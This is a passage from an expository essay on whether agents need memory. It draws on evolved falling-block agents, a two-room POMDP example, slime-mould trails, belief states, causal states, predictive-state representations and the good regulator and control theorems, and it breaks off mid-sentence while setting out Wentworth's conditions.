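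In *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, De Croon, van Dartel and Postma tested memoryless agents on a revised version of the task. Blocks fall for ten steps in a grid 20 cells wide, drifting two cells sideways at each step. The agent has four sensors in a row and can jump up to ten cells in either direction. It has to catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. For 90 per cent of the positions a block can occupy, the sensor reading does not show which size it is. The best memoryless agent still dealt correctly with 71 out of 80 blocks (88.75 per cent), where random behaviour would score 50 per cent.

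A jump can help the agent tell a small block from a large one. When only the agent's leftmost sensor is on, the right-hand edge of a block is above that sensor, but the rest of the block is out of view and could be either size. The agent then jumps four cells to the left. If the block was drifting left, the next reading shows its size, because a small block turns on the two middle sensors and a large one turns on the three on the left. If the block was drifting right, the next reading is ambiguous again. Once the agent has identified a large block, it can jump well clear of it. The distance between them then preserves a trace of what the agent saw, although nothing inside the agent does.

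This is consistent with the proof that a memoryless state adds nothing to the present input, because the agent's earlier actions have changed what that input contains.

How good a move is therefore depends on the moves that follow. De Croon and colleagues tested all 194,481 possible policies for an agent with two working sensors. The best scored 77.5 per cent, and every policy with that score jumped six cells one way or the other when both sensors were off. An agent that took, for each reading, the action with the best average score across all policies scored only 51.25 per cent. Movement also makes up for a lack of memory less well when the agent senses less. With one working sensor, the best possible score was about 61 per cent.

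### Two rooms that look the same

Nolfi also discusses agents between the two extremes, whose internal states record their recent actions. If an agent behaves in a regular way, this record can carry information about its surroundings.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a world with two states that look identical to the agent. Picture them as a west room and an east room with a door between them. At each step the agent tries to go east or west. If it moves into the other room, it earns 1 point. If it walks into the outer wall, it stays where it is and loses 1 point. Future points count for less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's total return is

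G = r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the first payoff, r₁ the second, and so on.

An agent that can see which room it is in earns 1 point at every step. Its return G is 1 plus 0.9 times the return from the next step on, which is also G, so G = 1 + 0.9G and G = 10.

Now take an agent that cannot see which room it is in, has no memory and never acts at random. It always gets the same input, so it must always do the same thing. Suppose it always tries to go east. If it starts in the west room, it earns 1 point and then walks into the east wall forever, for a return of 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. If it starts in the east room, it hits the wall on every step and gets −10.

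An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step has an even chance of choosing correctly in either room. Its expected payoff is 0 at every step, and so is its expected return.

The agent can do much better if it uses one bit of memory to remember its last move and then does the opposite. If its first move is right, it goes back and forth between the rooms for a return of 10. If its first move is wrong, it loses 1 point, stays where it is and then makes the right move every time, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

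| Agent | First move right | First move wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | 10 | – |
| Always does the same thing | −8 | −10 |
| Tosses a coin (expected return) | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates, using one bit of memory | 10 | 8 |

(The coin-tosser's figures are its expected return from either room, before the first toss.)

The example works because an agent that has just tried to go east is in the east room, whether it walked through the door or into the wall. Its location therefore records its last action, but the agent cannot read that record. From the second step on, the agent gains a point for changing its action and loses a point for repeating it.

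This also shows why a biased coin does worse. Suppose the agent goes east with probability (1 + q)/2 and west with probability (1 − q)/2. Two successive actions differ with probability (1 − q²)/2 and match with probability (1 + q²)/2, so the expected payoff at each step after the first is −q². If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, its expected return is −9q², which is highest when q is 0 and the coin is fair.

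The alternating agent's one bit of memory is effectively a state estimate. After the first step, it shows which room the agent is in, which the current view does not reveal. In the measure used for the earlier proof, it carries 1 bit of information about the world beyond the present input. As with the navigator's orders, this counts the agent's own actions among its inputs. More memory would not help here, because the only remaining uncertainty is about the first move, when the agent has no past to use.

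Singh and colleagues point out that one can make these gaps as large as one likes by raising the payoffs, but this changes the scale and not the comparison. The change of sign is more informative, since confusing just two states turns the best possible return into a loss for any memoryless agent that does not randomize its actions.

They recommended choosing actions partly at random rather than adding memory. They objected that methods for estimating hidden state usually make strong assumptions, such as knowing in advance how many states there are, and take a lot of computation. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies often do fairly well in partly visible worlds, but that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

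### Memory kept in the surroundings

An agent that cannot store a bit internally may be able to store it externally. The course notes on Braitenberg point out that a vehicle could leave marks in the sand. *Learning Policies with External Memory* studies agents that can set and clear external bits, which then form part of their input. With one such bit, a memoryless agent could alternate between the two rooms as well as any other agent.

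The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* seems to do something similar. It is a single large cell with no nervous system, and it leaves a trail of slime wherever it crawls. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) gave slime moulds a choice between two paths to identical food, one clean and one covered in slime. Thirty-nine out of 40 took the clean path. When both paths had slime, they went down either, so slime does not stop them from crawling over it.

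The researchers then set a problem that simple robots often fail to solve. They put a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and a well of sugar solution, with the open side facing the slime mould. The sugar spread through the jelly beneath the barrier, so a slime mould that followed it would crawl into the U and get stuck unless it moved away from the sugar for a while. Half of the 48 slime moulds started on a clean surface. The other half started on a surface that other slime moulds had crawled over for two days, which hid any trail the new ones left.

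On the clean surface, 23 of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours, but only 8 of 24 did on the coated surface. The successful ones took an average of 57 hours on the clean surface and 75 hours on the coated one, according to Reid's article in The Conversation, *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been*. Slime moulds on the coated surface also spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered.

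The coating might have dulled the slime mould's sense of sugar or slowed its movement. To check, Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the barrier. All but one slime mould in each group reached the sugar, and the coating made no detectable difference to their time, distance or speed. The coating therefore probably hindered the slime moulds in the original test by hiding the trail. These results don't rule out internal memory. The cell consists of many parts that pulse in rhythm and adjust to one another, so its state at one moment surely affects the next.

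It is harder to say whether the trail is part of the slime mould. *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012), a blog post, connects the experiment with the idea that a mind can extend into its surroundings, in this case through stigmergy, the use of traces left in the environment to guide later action. The slime mould makes the trail and depends on it, which favours counting the trail as part of the agent. But it cannot take the trail with it and can read only the part it is touching. It also avoids slime left by other slime moulds, so anyone can give it a false record of where it has been, as the experiment did by coating the surface with slime.

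Like the navigator's logbook, the trail is running memory if we count it as part of the agent, and a source of present input if we count it as part of the world. Either way, the slime mould can find its way out like this only if something preserves the effects of the past. The case for memory is therefore stronger for the agent and its surroundings together than for the agent alone.

Reid and colleagues suggest that this kind of external memory evolved first and led to internal memory. For that to be true, external memory must be able to work without a nervous system, and their experiment shows that it can. But an experiment on a living species cannot show what the ancestors of animals did.

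### When the task needs a longer memory

Internal memory would give little evolutionary advantage if moving about and leaving traces were always enough. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested what happens as a task demands more memory. They evolved small networks to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each network had two sensors with a gap of one unit between them, two motors and at most four hidden elements, all either on or off. The four tasks differed only in block widths, and each had 50 separate runs of 60,000 generations.

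| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average final score | Best score with one hidden element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 92% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 78% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 77% |

In task 1, only the wide block can turn on both sensors, so a single reading can reveal its size. The network needs memory only to work out which way the block is moving. In task 2, neither block is wide enough to turn on both sensors, so the network also needs memory to work out size. Task 3 requires similar use of memory but has more sizes to tell apart. In task 4, the network has to combine readings from at least three steps.

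Albantakis and colleagues measured the networks' complexity in two main ways. They counted "concepts", roughly the distinct functions that hidden elements perform alone or together. They also calculated integrated information, or Φ, a quantity from a theory of consciousness developed by Giulio Tononi, a co-author of the study. Φ measures how much cutting a network in two at its weakest point would change its causal structure. Both measures ended higher in task 4 than in task 1. Task 4 was also harder, so the researchers compared its seven best runs with task 1 at about the same score, and the difference grew.

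Φ does not measure memory, however. A hidden element that feeds its output back to itself can store a bit, but a network whose only loops are of this kind has a Φ of zero. In task 1, seven of the thirteen runs that produced perfect scores ended with such networks. But in task 4, all eight networks that scored above 90 per cent had a positive Φ. That may be because the limit of four hidden elements favours networks that use the same element for several purposes. The authors accept that a network with zero Φ could in principle solve any of the tasks, given enough elements and time.

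They also reran task 1 with one sensor disabled, so that a single reading could no longer show how wide a block was. The best score with one hidden element fell from 92 to 67 per cent, and the networks evolved about as much complexity as in task 4, although the blocks had not changed.

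## What must an agent keep of its past, and what can it discard?

An agent that needs memory can store a compressed version of its history, because the full history grows with every step and soon contains far more than the agent can use. *The Bayesian Agent* sets two requirements for this compressed memory. It should preserve everything the agent can learn about the world from its history. The agent must also be able to compute it from only the previous memory and the new input, because it no longer has the earlier inputs.

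### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any function of some data. The balance of a bank account, for example, is a function of all its past deposits and withdrawals. Like any other processing, computing a statistic can't add information, so if h is the history, X the quantity of interest and T(h) the statistic, then

I(T(h); X) ≤ I(h; X).

A statistic is sufficient when the two sides are equal, so it loses nothing relevant to X. Suppose X is the amount the account's owner could withdraw today. The balance is sufficient, because the order and dates of the payments make no further difference. The full list of payments is also sufficient, but much longer. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains no superfluous detail. The balance is minimal here, unlike the list.

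Whether a summary of the past is sufficient depends on what the agent needs to know. A bank account's current balance, for example, does not show whether the account was ever overdrawn, so a lender considering a loan to the owner needs more than the balance.

Cosma Shalizi's *Prediction Processes* (2016) explains why sufficiency is useful, citing a proof by the statisticians David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. They showed that an agent can carry out its best strategy using only a sufficient statistic, however serious each kind of error is. A designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which errors will matter most, though a particular task may need much less information than a sufficient statistic contains.

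### Updating a belief

For inferring the hidden state of the world, the standard sufficient statistic is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. The belief state is also minimal, because it can be computed from any summary that keeps all the history's information about the present state.

Let B(w) be the probability that the agent currently gives to the world state w. The agent takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief is

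B′(w′) = σ(o | w′) × Σ p(w′ | w, a) B(w) ÷ Z,

where the sum runs over all the old states w. Here p(w′ | w, a) is the probability that the world moves from w to w′ after action a, σ(o | w′) is the probability of observing o in state w′, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After one attempt to go east, the lost robot's belief across the row of four squares was 10, 45, 0 and 45 per cent. It gets its second set of figures by updating this belief when it tries to go east again, which works with probability 0.9.

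1. The robot predicts where it will be. It ends on the first square only if it slips west from the first or second, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.055. The probabilities for the other three squares are 0.09, 0.45 and 0.405.
2. It sees a blank square, which rules out the goal. The three remaining probabilities add up to 0.55.
3. It divides each of them by 0.55, which gives the familiar 10, 16 and 74 per cent.

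The robot used only its last belief, its last action and the new observation, so it can forget everything earlier. It won't need that history for later predictions either, because in a POMDP the past affects the future only through the present state.

The update also relies on p and σ, which a designer can build into the agent's fixed structure. They affect what the agent should learn from an observation. In the discussion beneath *The Bayesian Agent*, the author imagines 100 recording studios, each in use on half of all days. A red light outside means that a session is on, except at one studio, where the light is reversed. Three people see a red light outside a studio. The first doesn't know what the lights mean and still gives even odds that there is a session inside. The second knows that one studio has a reversed light, but not which, and puts the chance of a session at 99 per cent. The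 third knows that this studio has the reversed light and is sure that there is no session. All three have updated correctly on what they knew, but the first has no reason to remember the light.

### Forgetting what is no longer true

*Update Then Forget* (royf, 2013) argues that an ideal agent should forget a piece of evidence once it has updated on it. In the post's example, a poker player might gain about 50 bits of information about the order of the deck during a hand, and perhaps 2 or 3 of those bits also reveal something about an opponent's character. When the player shuffles, those 2 or 3 bits still apply because the opponent's character stays the same. The rest no longer describe anything in the present, even though the player's memory has not changed.

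With W for the world, A for the action and M for the memory, the amount that becomes useless in one step is

I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ) − I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ).

An agent's memory is connected with the next world state only through the present state and the action, so it can't carry more information about the next state than about those two together. Memory is still useful for facts that remain true but are out of sight. For example, a card dealer who stacks the deck instead of shuffling it should remember where the aces are.

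This advice is for an agent that updates perfectly. As royf points out, people update badly, so they are better off keeping the original evidence and checking their reasoning against it. A belief state is sufficient only if p and σ are right. If they turn out to be wrong, the agent can recompute its belief only if it has kept its history. Belief states can also be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world have more than a billion possible combinations, and a full belief assigns a probability to each. A commenter on the post calls this "incredibly inefficient and wasteful".

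### Causal states

In *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, the narrator's partner doesn't know that the narrator has copied a presentation to a laptop for a meeting. Once she opens the laptop and sees the file, she no longer needs to know how it got there to predict whether they will have it at the meeting.

She could look inside the laptop, but often an observer has only a stream of observations and no list of the hidden states behind it. Any method of predicting such a stream sorts histories into groups, as *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out, because it treats alike all histories that lead it to the same forecast. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed sorting histories by the correct forecast. Two histories u and v belong to the same causal state if

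P(future | u) = P(future | v)

for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states predict the future as well as the whole history does, and that no set of states that predicts equally well is simpler. Any other set that predicts as well and is as simple groups histories in the same way, except perhaps for histories with zero probability, so the causal state is the unique minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the process. The proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities and that these don't change over time.

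If an agent remembers only the causal state, no new observation can make a forgotten detail relevant again. Suppose u and v are in the same causal state, and the next observation is a. Let F be anything that might happen after that.

1. "First a, then F" is itself a possible future, so it has the same probability after u as after v.
2. That probability is P(a | u) × P(F | u, a) after u, and P(a | v) × P(F | v, a) after v.
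3. P(a | u) = P(a | v), because a is also a possible future. Dividing by it leaves P(F | u, a) = P(F | v, a).

The two histories therefore still predict the same future after a, so the old causal state and the new observation determine the new causal state.

The definition groups histories together only if they give the same forecasts for futures of every length. An agent that wants to predict only the next observation can sometimes use coarser groups, but it may then be unable to tell which group it is in after that observation. If a lamp repeatedly flashes green, green, red, the two groups "green comes next" and "red comes next" are enough to predict the next flash. But an agent that remembers only that green comes next, and then sees green, can't tell whether it was the first green or the second. To keep predicting correctly, it has to track all three positions in the cycle.

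The word "causal" is too strong. Shalizi, who was Crutchfield's student, notes that physicists use it more loosely than statisticians do, and that the construction predicts what will happen, not what would happen if someone intervened. He prefers "predictive states". He also counts at least six independent inventions of the idea, the earliest by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s.

### Two ways to measure memory

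The statistical complexity of a process, C, is the entropy of its causal states. It measures how much information about the past an optimal predictor must keep. The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, which is how much the past reveals about the future.

E is never larger than C, since the causal state contains all the information the past provides about the future. E can be smaller than C, which may seem odd, because a predictor must then store more information about the past than the past provides about the future.

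Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, calculate both quantities for two sources of 0s and 1s. One is the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row. To generate it, toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 01 for tails. (The name comes from the number of allowed sequences, which grows by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, with each added symbol.)

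Heads and tails are equally common, so two thirds of the symbols are 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. After a 0, a 1 always follows, which leaves none. The average uncertainty is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol.

Nothing before the latest symbol affects these odds, so a predictor that sees that symbol can forecast optimally without memory.

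The process has two causal states, "the last symbol was 1" and "the last symbol was 0", with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Its statistical complexity is the entropy of those probabilities, about 0.918 bits. The next symbol has the same probabilities if the past is unknown, so its uncertainty is also 0.918 bits. Knowing the past reduces this to 0.667 bits. The difference, 0.252 bits, is the excess entropy, because once the next symbol is known, the past adds no information about later symbols.

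A predictor of the golden mean process must therefore keep 0.918 bits about the past to gain 0.252 bits about the future. It needs to know whether the last symbol was a 0, but this often can't be inferred from the symbols that follow, because a 1 always follows a 0 and also follows a 1 half the time.

### A source that needs one bit of running memory

In the even process, 1s come only in runs of even length. You can generate it by tossing a fair coin again, but writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. Two thirds of the symbols are again 1s.

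Consider a predictor that sees only the latest symbol. After a 0, a new coin toss decides what comes next, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a 1, the predictor can't tell whether that 1 was the first or second of its pair, and the two are equally likely. If it was the first, another 1 must follow. If it was the second, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance of a 0 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and a variable with odds of 1/4 and 3/4 has an entropy of about 0.811 bits. On average, the uncertainty is

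1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 ≈ 0.874 bits per symbol.

Now suppose the predictor also knows whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, as it is two thirds of the time, a new toss decides the next symbol and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it is odd, a 1 must follow and there is no uncertainty. The average falls to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits, the best any predictor can do.

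Remembering more of the latest symbols also helps, but no fixed number of them is always enough. If the remembered stretch contains a 0, the predictor can count the 1s after it. If the stretch is all 1s, the parity remains in doubt. The same method of calculation gives these figures:

| What the predictor has | Uncertainty about the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.918 bits |
| The latest symbol | 0.874 bits |
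| The last two symbols | 0.792 bits |
| The last four symbols | 0.730 bits |
| The last ten symbols | 0.675 bits |
| The parity | 0.667 bits |

A predictor that stores the last ten symbols is still slightly worse than one that stores a single yes-or-no variable, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even. The second predictor resets the variable to "even" after a 0 and flips it after a 1. Prediction requires both this update rule, which is fixed structure and contains the dynamics model, and the variable, which is running memory and contains the state estimate.

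A predictor that begins partway through the sequence cannot determine the parity until a 0 appears, which takes just over three symbols on average. Until then it is in what computational mechanics calls a transient causal state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such states as the effort needed to synchronise with the process.

The two causal states of the even process, even and odd, have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits, the same as that of the golden mean process. Its excess entropy is also 0.918 bits, because counting the 1s before the next 0 always reveals the parity.

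| Process | Lowest possible uncertainty | Statistical complexity | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean | 0.667 bits | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits |
| Even | 0.667 bits | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |

Statistical complexity therefore does not show whether an agent needs running memory, because it counts everything an optimal predictor has to know about the past, including whatever the latest symbol supplies. The need for running memory depends on how much uncertainty about the causal state remains after the agent sees that symbol. This uncertainty is zero in the golden mean process, while in the even process it is 1 bit after a 1 and zero after a 0, which averages to two thirds of a bit. The parity variable adds the same two thirds of a bit to the present input under R, the measure Marstaller and colleagues used for their falling-block agents.

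### Predictions in place of hidden causes

To maintain a belief state, an agent needs a list of the world's possible hidden states, which *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a strong assumption. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive-state representations, which don't need this list. The agent stores predictions of what it would observe if it acted in certain ways, instead of guesses about hidden states. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes these as predictions about experiments one could carry out on the system.

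A test is a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The predictions for a few core tests can be enough to determine the predictions for all the others.

The lost robot gives probabilities of 10, 16 and 74 per cent to the three blank squares, which are the first, second and fourth. If it tries to go east, it will see the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.74, or about 22 per cent. If it tries to go west, the probability is about 68 per cent. If we know these two predictions and the robot's dynamics, we can solve two equations to recover the probabilities of the second and fourth squares, and the first square has the remaining probability. The robot could therefore store only the two predictions and keep the same information without any record of squares.

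To predict the even process, an agent needs to store only its current prediction q, the probability that the next symbol is 1. After a 0, the agent sets q to 1/2. After a 1, it replaces q with 1/(2q). Starting from 1/2, a 1 changes q to 1 and another 1 changes it back to 1/2, so the agent doesn't need to separately store whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The rule also works for an agent that begins partway through the sequence, if it starts with q at 2/3. Each 1 then switches q between 3/4 and 2/3 until the first 0 arrives.

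*Predictive-State Decoders* (2017) relies on a one-to-one correspondence between beliefs about hidden states and predictions of future observations, which exists only if different beliefs always lead to different predictions. If two hidden states never differ in anything the agent could observe, a belief state still gives each its own probability, while a predictive state doesn't distinguish them. A belief state can therefore contain more than prediction requires, even when it is a minimal summary of the hidden state.

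Singh, James and Rudary showed that predictive-state representations are more general than either hidden-state models or models that remember a fixed number of recent observations. These representations also have the practical advantage that an agent can check its predictions against what it later observes. *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) contrasts predictive-state representations with ordinary recurrent neural networks, which also update an internal state step by step but don't give that state a specific meaning. According to *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (2017), using observable quantities also makes it possible to design efficient learning methods that don't get stuck on poor solutions.

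Predicting observations is not always enough for choosing actions. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that the original version has trouble predicting rewards. If two situations produce the same observations but different rewards, a summary built only to predict observations will treat them as the same. A later version treats rewards as additional observations, which works if the agent can see its rewards while it acts.

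### When memory has a cost

So far the aim has been to lose nothing. An agent with limited memory may prefer to give up some accuracy. The information bottleneck, a method introduced by Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, makes this trade-off precise. In the description given by *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, it takes two related variables and looks for a compressed version of one that still predicts the other. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, apply it to the past and the future. They look for the memory R that maximises

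I(R; future) − λ I(past; R).

The first term is how much information the memory carries about the future, and the second is how much it retains about the past. λ is the number of bits of prediction that an extra bit of memory must add to be worth keeping.

The best memory assigns a history h to a memory state r with a probability proportional to

P(r) × exp(−D/λ),

where D measures how far the forecast that goes with r differs from the correct forecast for h. When λ is large, these assignments are blurred, and histories with quite different futures can share a memory state. As λ shrinks, each history goes to the state with the closest forecast, and Still and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the causal states. A small price is essential. If memory is completely free, a needlessly detailed memory scores just as well as the causal states, and nothing favours the simpler one.

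One of their examples is the sequence 0011, repeated forever. Its past and future share 2 bits, which identify the current position in the cycle, and each bit of memory provides a full bit of prediction. It is therefore worth remembering the position at any price below 1 and nothing at any price above it. The even process works in the same way, because its statistical complexity and excess entropy are equal. For the golden mean process, a complete memory costs 0.918 bits and provides 0.252, a ratio that *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) gives as 0.27. If λ is higher than that, remembering the whole causal state is worse than remembering nothing. (The bottleneck charges for the latest symbol as for any other part of the past, although a memoryless agent gets it for free.)

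The present input can be enough for prediction if it includes the right quantities. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) applies the information bottleneck to motion in which the latest position and velocity contain everything useful for predicting the future. An agent that senses both needs no running memory to predict such motion, but one that senses only position has to compare it with earlier positions to estimate velocity.

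### When memory is too small

An agent whose memory is too small sees a world that looks more random than it is. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, describe how missed regularities are converted into apparent randomness. An observer who sees only the latest symbol of the even process has 0.874 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Of these, 0.207 come from not knowing whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, and the rest come from the process's coin flips. This observer will find that a 0 follows a 1 a quarter of the time, as predicted, so checking forecasts against these frequencies won't reveal that anything is missing.

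Whether the loss matters depends on the task. Suppose an agent only has to guess the next symbol of the even process, and all mistakes count equally. An agent with no memory can always guess 1 and will be wrong a third of the time. An agent that tracks whether the current run of 1s is odd or even makes better forecasts, because it knows that a 1 must follow an odd run. But otherwise it can do no better than a coin toss, so its guesses are also wrong a third of the time.

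Under different payoffs, the agent can bet at each step that the next symbol is 1, winning 1 point if it is right and losing 3 if it is wrong, or decline to bet. An agent that sees only the latest symbol cannot expect to gain points, because even after a 1, the expected gain from a bet is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. An agent that tracks the parity can limit its bets to steps where a 1 is certain, which are a third of all steps, and so gain a third of a point per step on average.

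## Does successful control require an internal model?

In the betting game on the even process, an agent profits only if it tracks something it cannot see. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, thought they had proved more generally that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. They concluded that designers of complex regulators have to make models, and that a brain good at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

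A proof that successful control requires an internal model would support the argument for memory only if "model" meant something that a memoryless system cannot have. In most theorems about control, "model" is defined in a way that lets a memoryless system have one.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

One of Conant and Ashby's examples of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture vary from shot to shot, and the hunter has to compensate for them. In general, let W be the state of the system, A the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which W and A determine together. Conant and Ashby consider calling a regulator successful when the outcome falls in a desired set, but instead define an optimal regulator as one that minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome.

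The proof depends on the lemma that, in any given state of the system, an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome. Suppose that in some state its actions sometimes lead to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂. In that state, it could instead favor the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. This would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.

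For example, suppose half of all days are cold and the rest are mild. Heating makes a room comfortable on cold days and too hot on mild ones. A regulator that never heats on mild days, and heats on nine cold days out of ten, leaves the room comfortable on 95 per cent of days and chilly on the other 5 per cent, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.29 bits. If the regulator heats on every cold day, the entropy falls to zero.

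An optimal regulator could still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator takes one particular action in each state. Its action is therefore a function of the state, A = h(W), and the theorem calls the regulator a model only in this sense.

The good regulator theorem requires little of a model. John Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator which passes on the system's state unchanged would count as a model, however complicated the system is. A regulator that always takes the same action would also count if that action gives the best result in every state, even though the regulator never responds to the system.

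The theorem doesn't require memory either. It assumes that the regulator can respond to W itself, so there is none of the hidden state that makes memory necessary for the lost robot and the navigator. The framework does allow regulators with memory, since Conant and Ashby say that their variables can depend on earlier times.

They also describe a cow that regulates its temperature in two ways. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the temperature has dropped. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, its temperature rises without dropping first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold. The cow anticipates a change in its blood temperature using only its present input and a fixed connection between cold skin and heat production.

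Critics also object to the theorem's definition of success. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing achieves a lower entropy than one that tries to clean them, because doing nothing always leaves rubbish everywhere, while cleaning sometimes works and sometimes fails. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy was desirable, only that it was regular. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

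*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the theorem to regulators that receive only some data about the system. It proves that if two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's state, the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action after both. The regulator therefore behaves as if it worked out those probabilities and chose its action from them alone. But the proof concerns only inputs and outputs, as the post emphasizes. A regulator that looked up the same actions in a table would behave identically without working out any probabilities.

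Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. According to *The Internal Model Principle*, people often summarise it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that, under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. The classical version applies only to linear systems whose rules don't change. In such a system, a heater that must exactly offset a steady draught of unknown strength needs a part that adds up past errors, and this running total is a form of memory. An ordinary thermostat doesn't need this part because it only has to keep the room roughly at the right temperature.

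### How much information a controller needs

A hand brake stops a car regardless of its speed. Engineers call this open-loop control because the action does not depend on the state of the thing controlled, whereas in closed-loop control it does. Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much difference that dependence can make in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000).

Let W be the state of the world before the controller acts and W′ the state afterwards. Let M be the controller's internal state, which selects its action. Then

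H(W) − H(W′) ≤ ΔH + I(W; M),

where ΔH is the most entropy that any open-loop action could remove, whatever the initial probabilities. Each bit of information about the world therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

1. Suppose that M has the value m. The controller then takes a fixed action on a world whose state has the probabilities P(w | m). An open-loop controller could take the same action on a world with those probabilities, so the action removes at most ΔH.
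2. Averaging over the values of M gives H(W′ | M) ≥ H(W | M) − ΔH.
3. Uncertainty about W′ can only be greater, or the same, for someone who doesn't know M. So H(W′) ≥ H(W | M) − ΔH.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(W) gives the theorem, because H(W) − H(W | M) is I(W; M).

Their main example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. An open-loop controller achieves nothing, since flipping a random switch leaves it random. A controller with a perfect sensor can make the switch always end down by flipping it only when it is up, which uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, its reading carries about 0.53 bits and the switch ends in the wrong position one time in ten. The controller then removes about 0.53 bits of entropy, again as much as the theorem allows.

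In both cases M is only a copy of the current sensor reading, so the controller has no memory. The theorem requires the controller to have information about the world, but its current input can supply all of that information.

Fixed structure can also affect how well a controller uses this information. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures how far an object is from its target and pushes it back by that distance. Suppose the object's errors and the sensor's errors follow bell curves of the same width. The reading then carries half a bit of information, but pushing by the full measured distance removes no entropy, because it only replaces the object's error with the sensor's. Pushing by half the measured distance removes the full half bit. In general, the best fraction is

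P/(P + N),

where P is the variance of the object's position and N is the variance of the sensor's noise. The right setting therefore depends on how far the object usually strays, which no single reading can show. A designer can build this into the controller.

The theorem also gives a test for memory when combined with the proof that a memoryless state carries no more information than its input, O. A memoryless controller can remove at most ΔH + I(W; O) of entropy, so a controller that removes more must have running memory or an uncounted sensor. Suppose the navigator in fog is equally likely to be heading towards the harbour or away from it, and can only hold her course or reverse it. If she always ends up heading towards the harbour, she has removed one bit of entropy without any information from her view.

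*Goal directed optimisation requires information* proves a similar result, with a correction term, for controllers that bring the world closer to a goal. This partly answers the complaint that low entropy need not be good. The post uses mutual information as a simple proxy for world modelling, but the proxy is very generous, because a controller that copies a switch's position counts as modelling the world.

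### When the data come before the decision

In Wentworth's own version of the theorem, the regulator has to store something. It first receives data X about the state of the world W, and keeps a summary M. Later it receives Y, which determines the decision it faces. Y is independent of X and W, so it gives no further evidence about the state of the world. The regulator then chooses an action using only M and Y. Wentworth sets four conditions:

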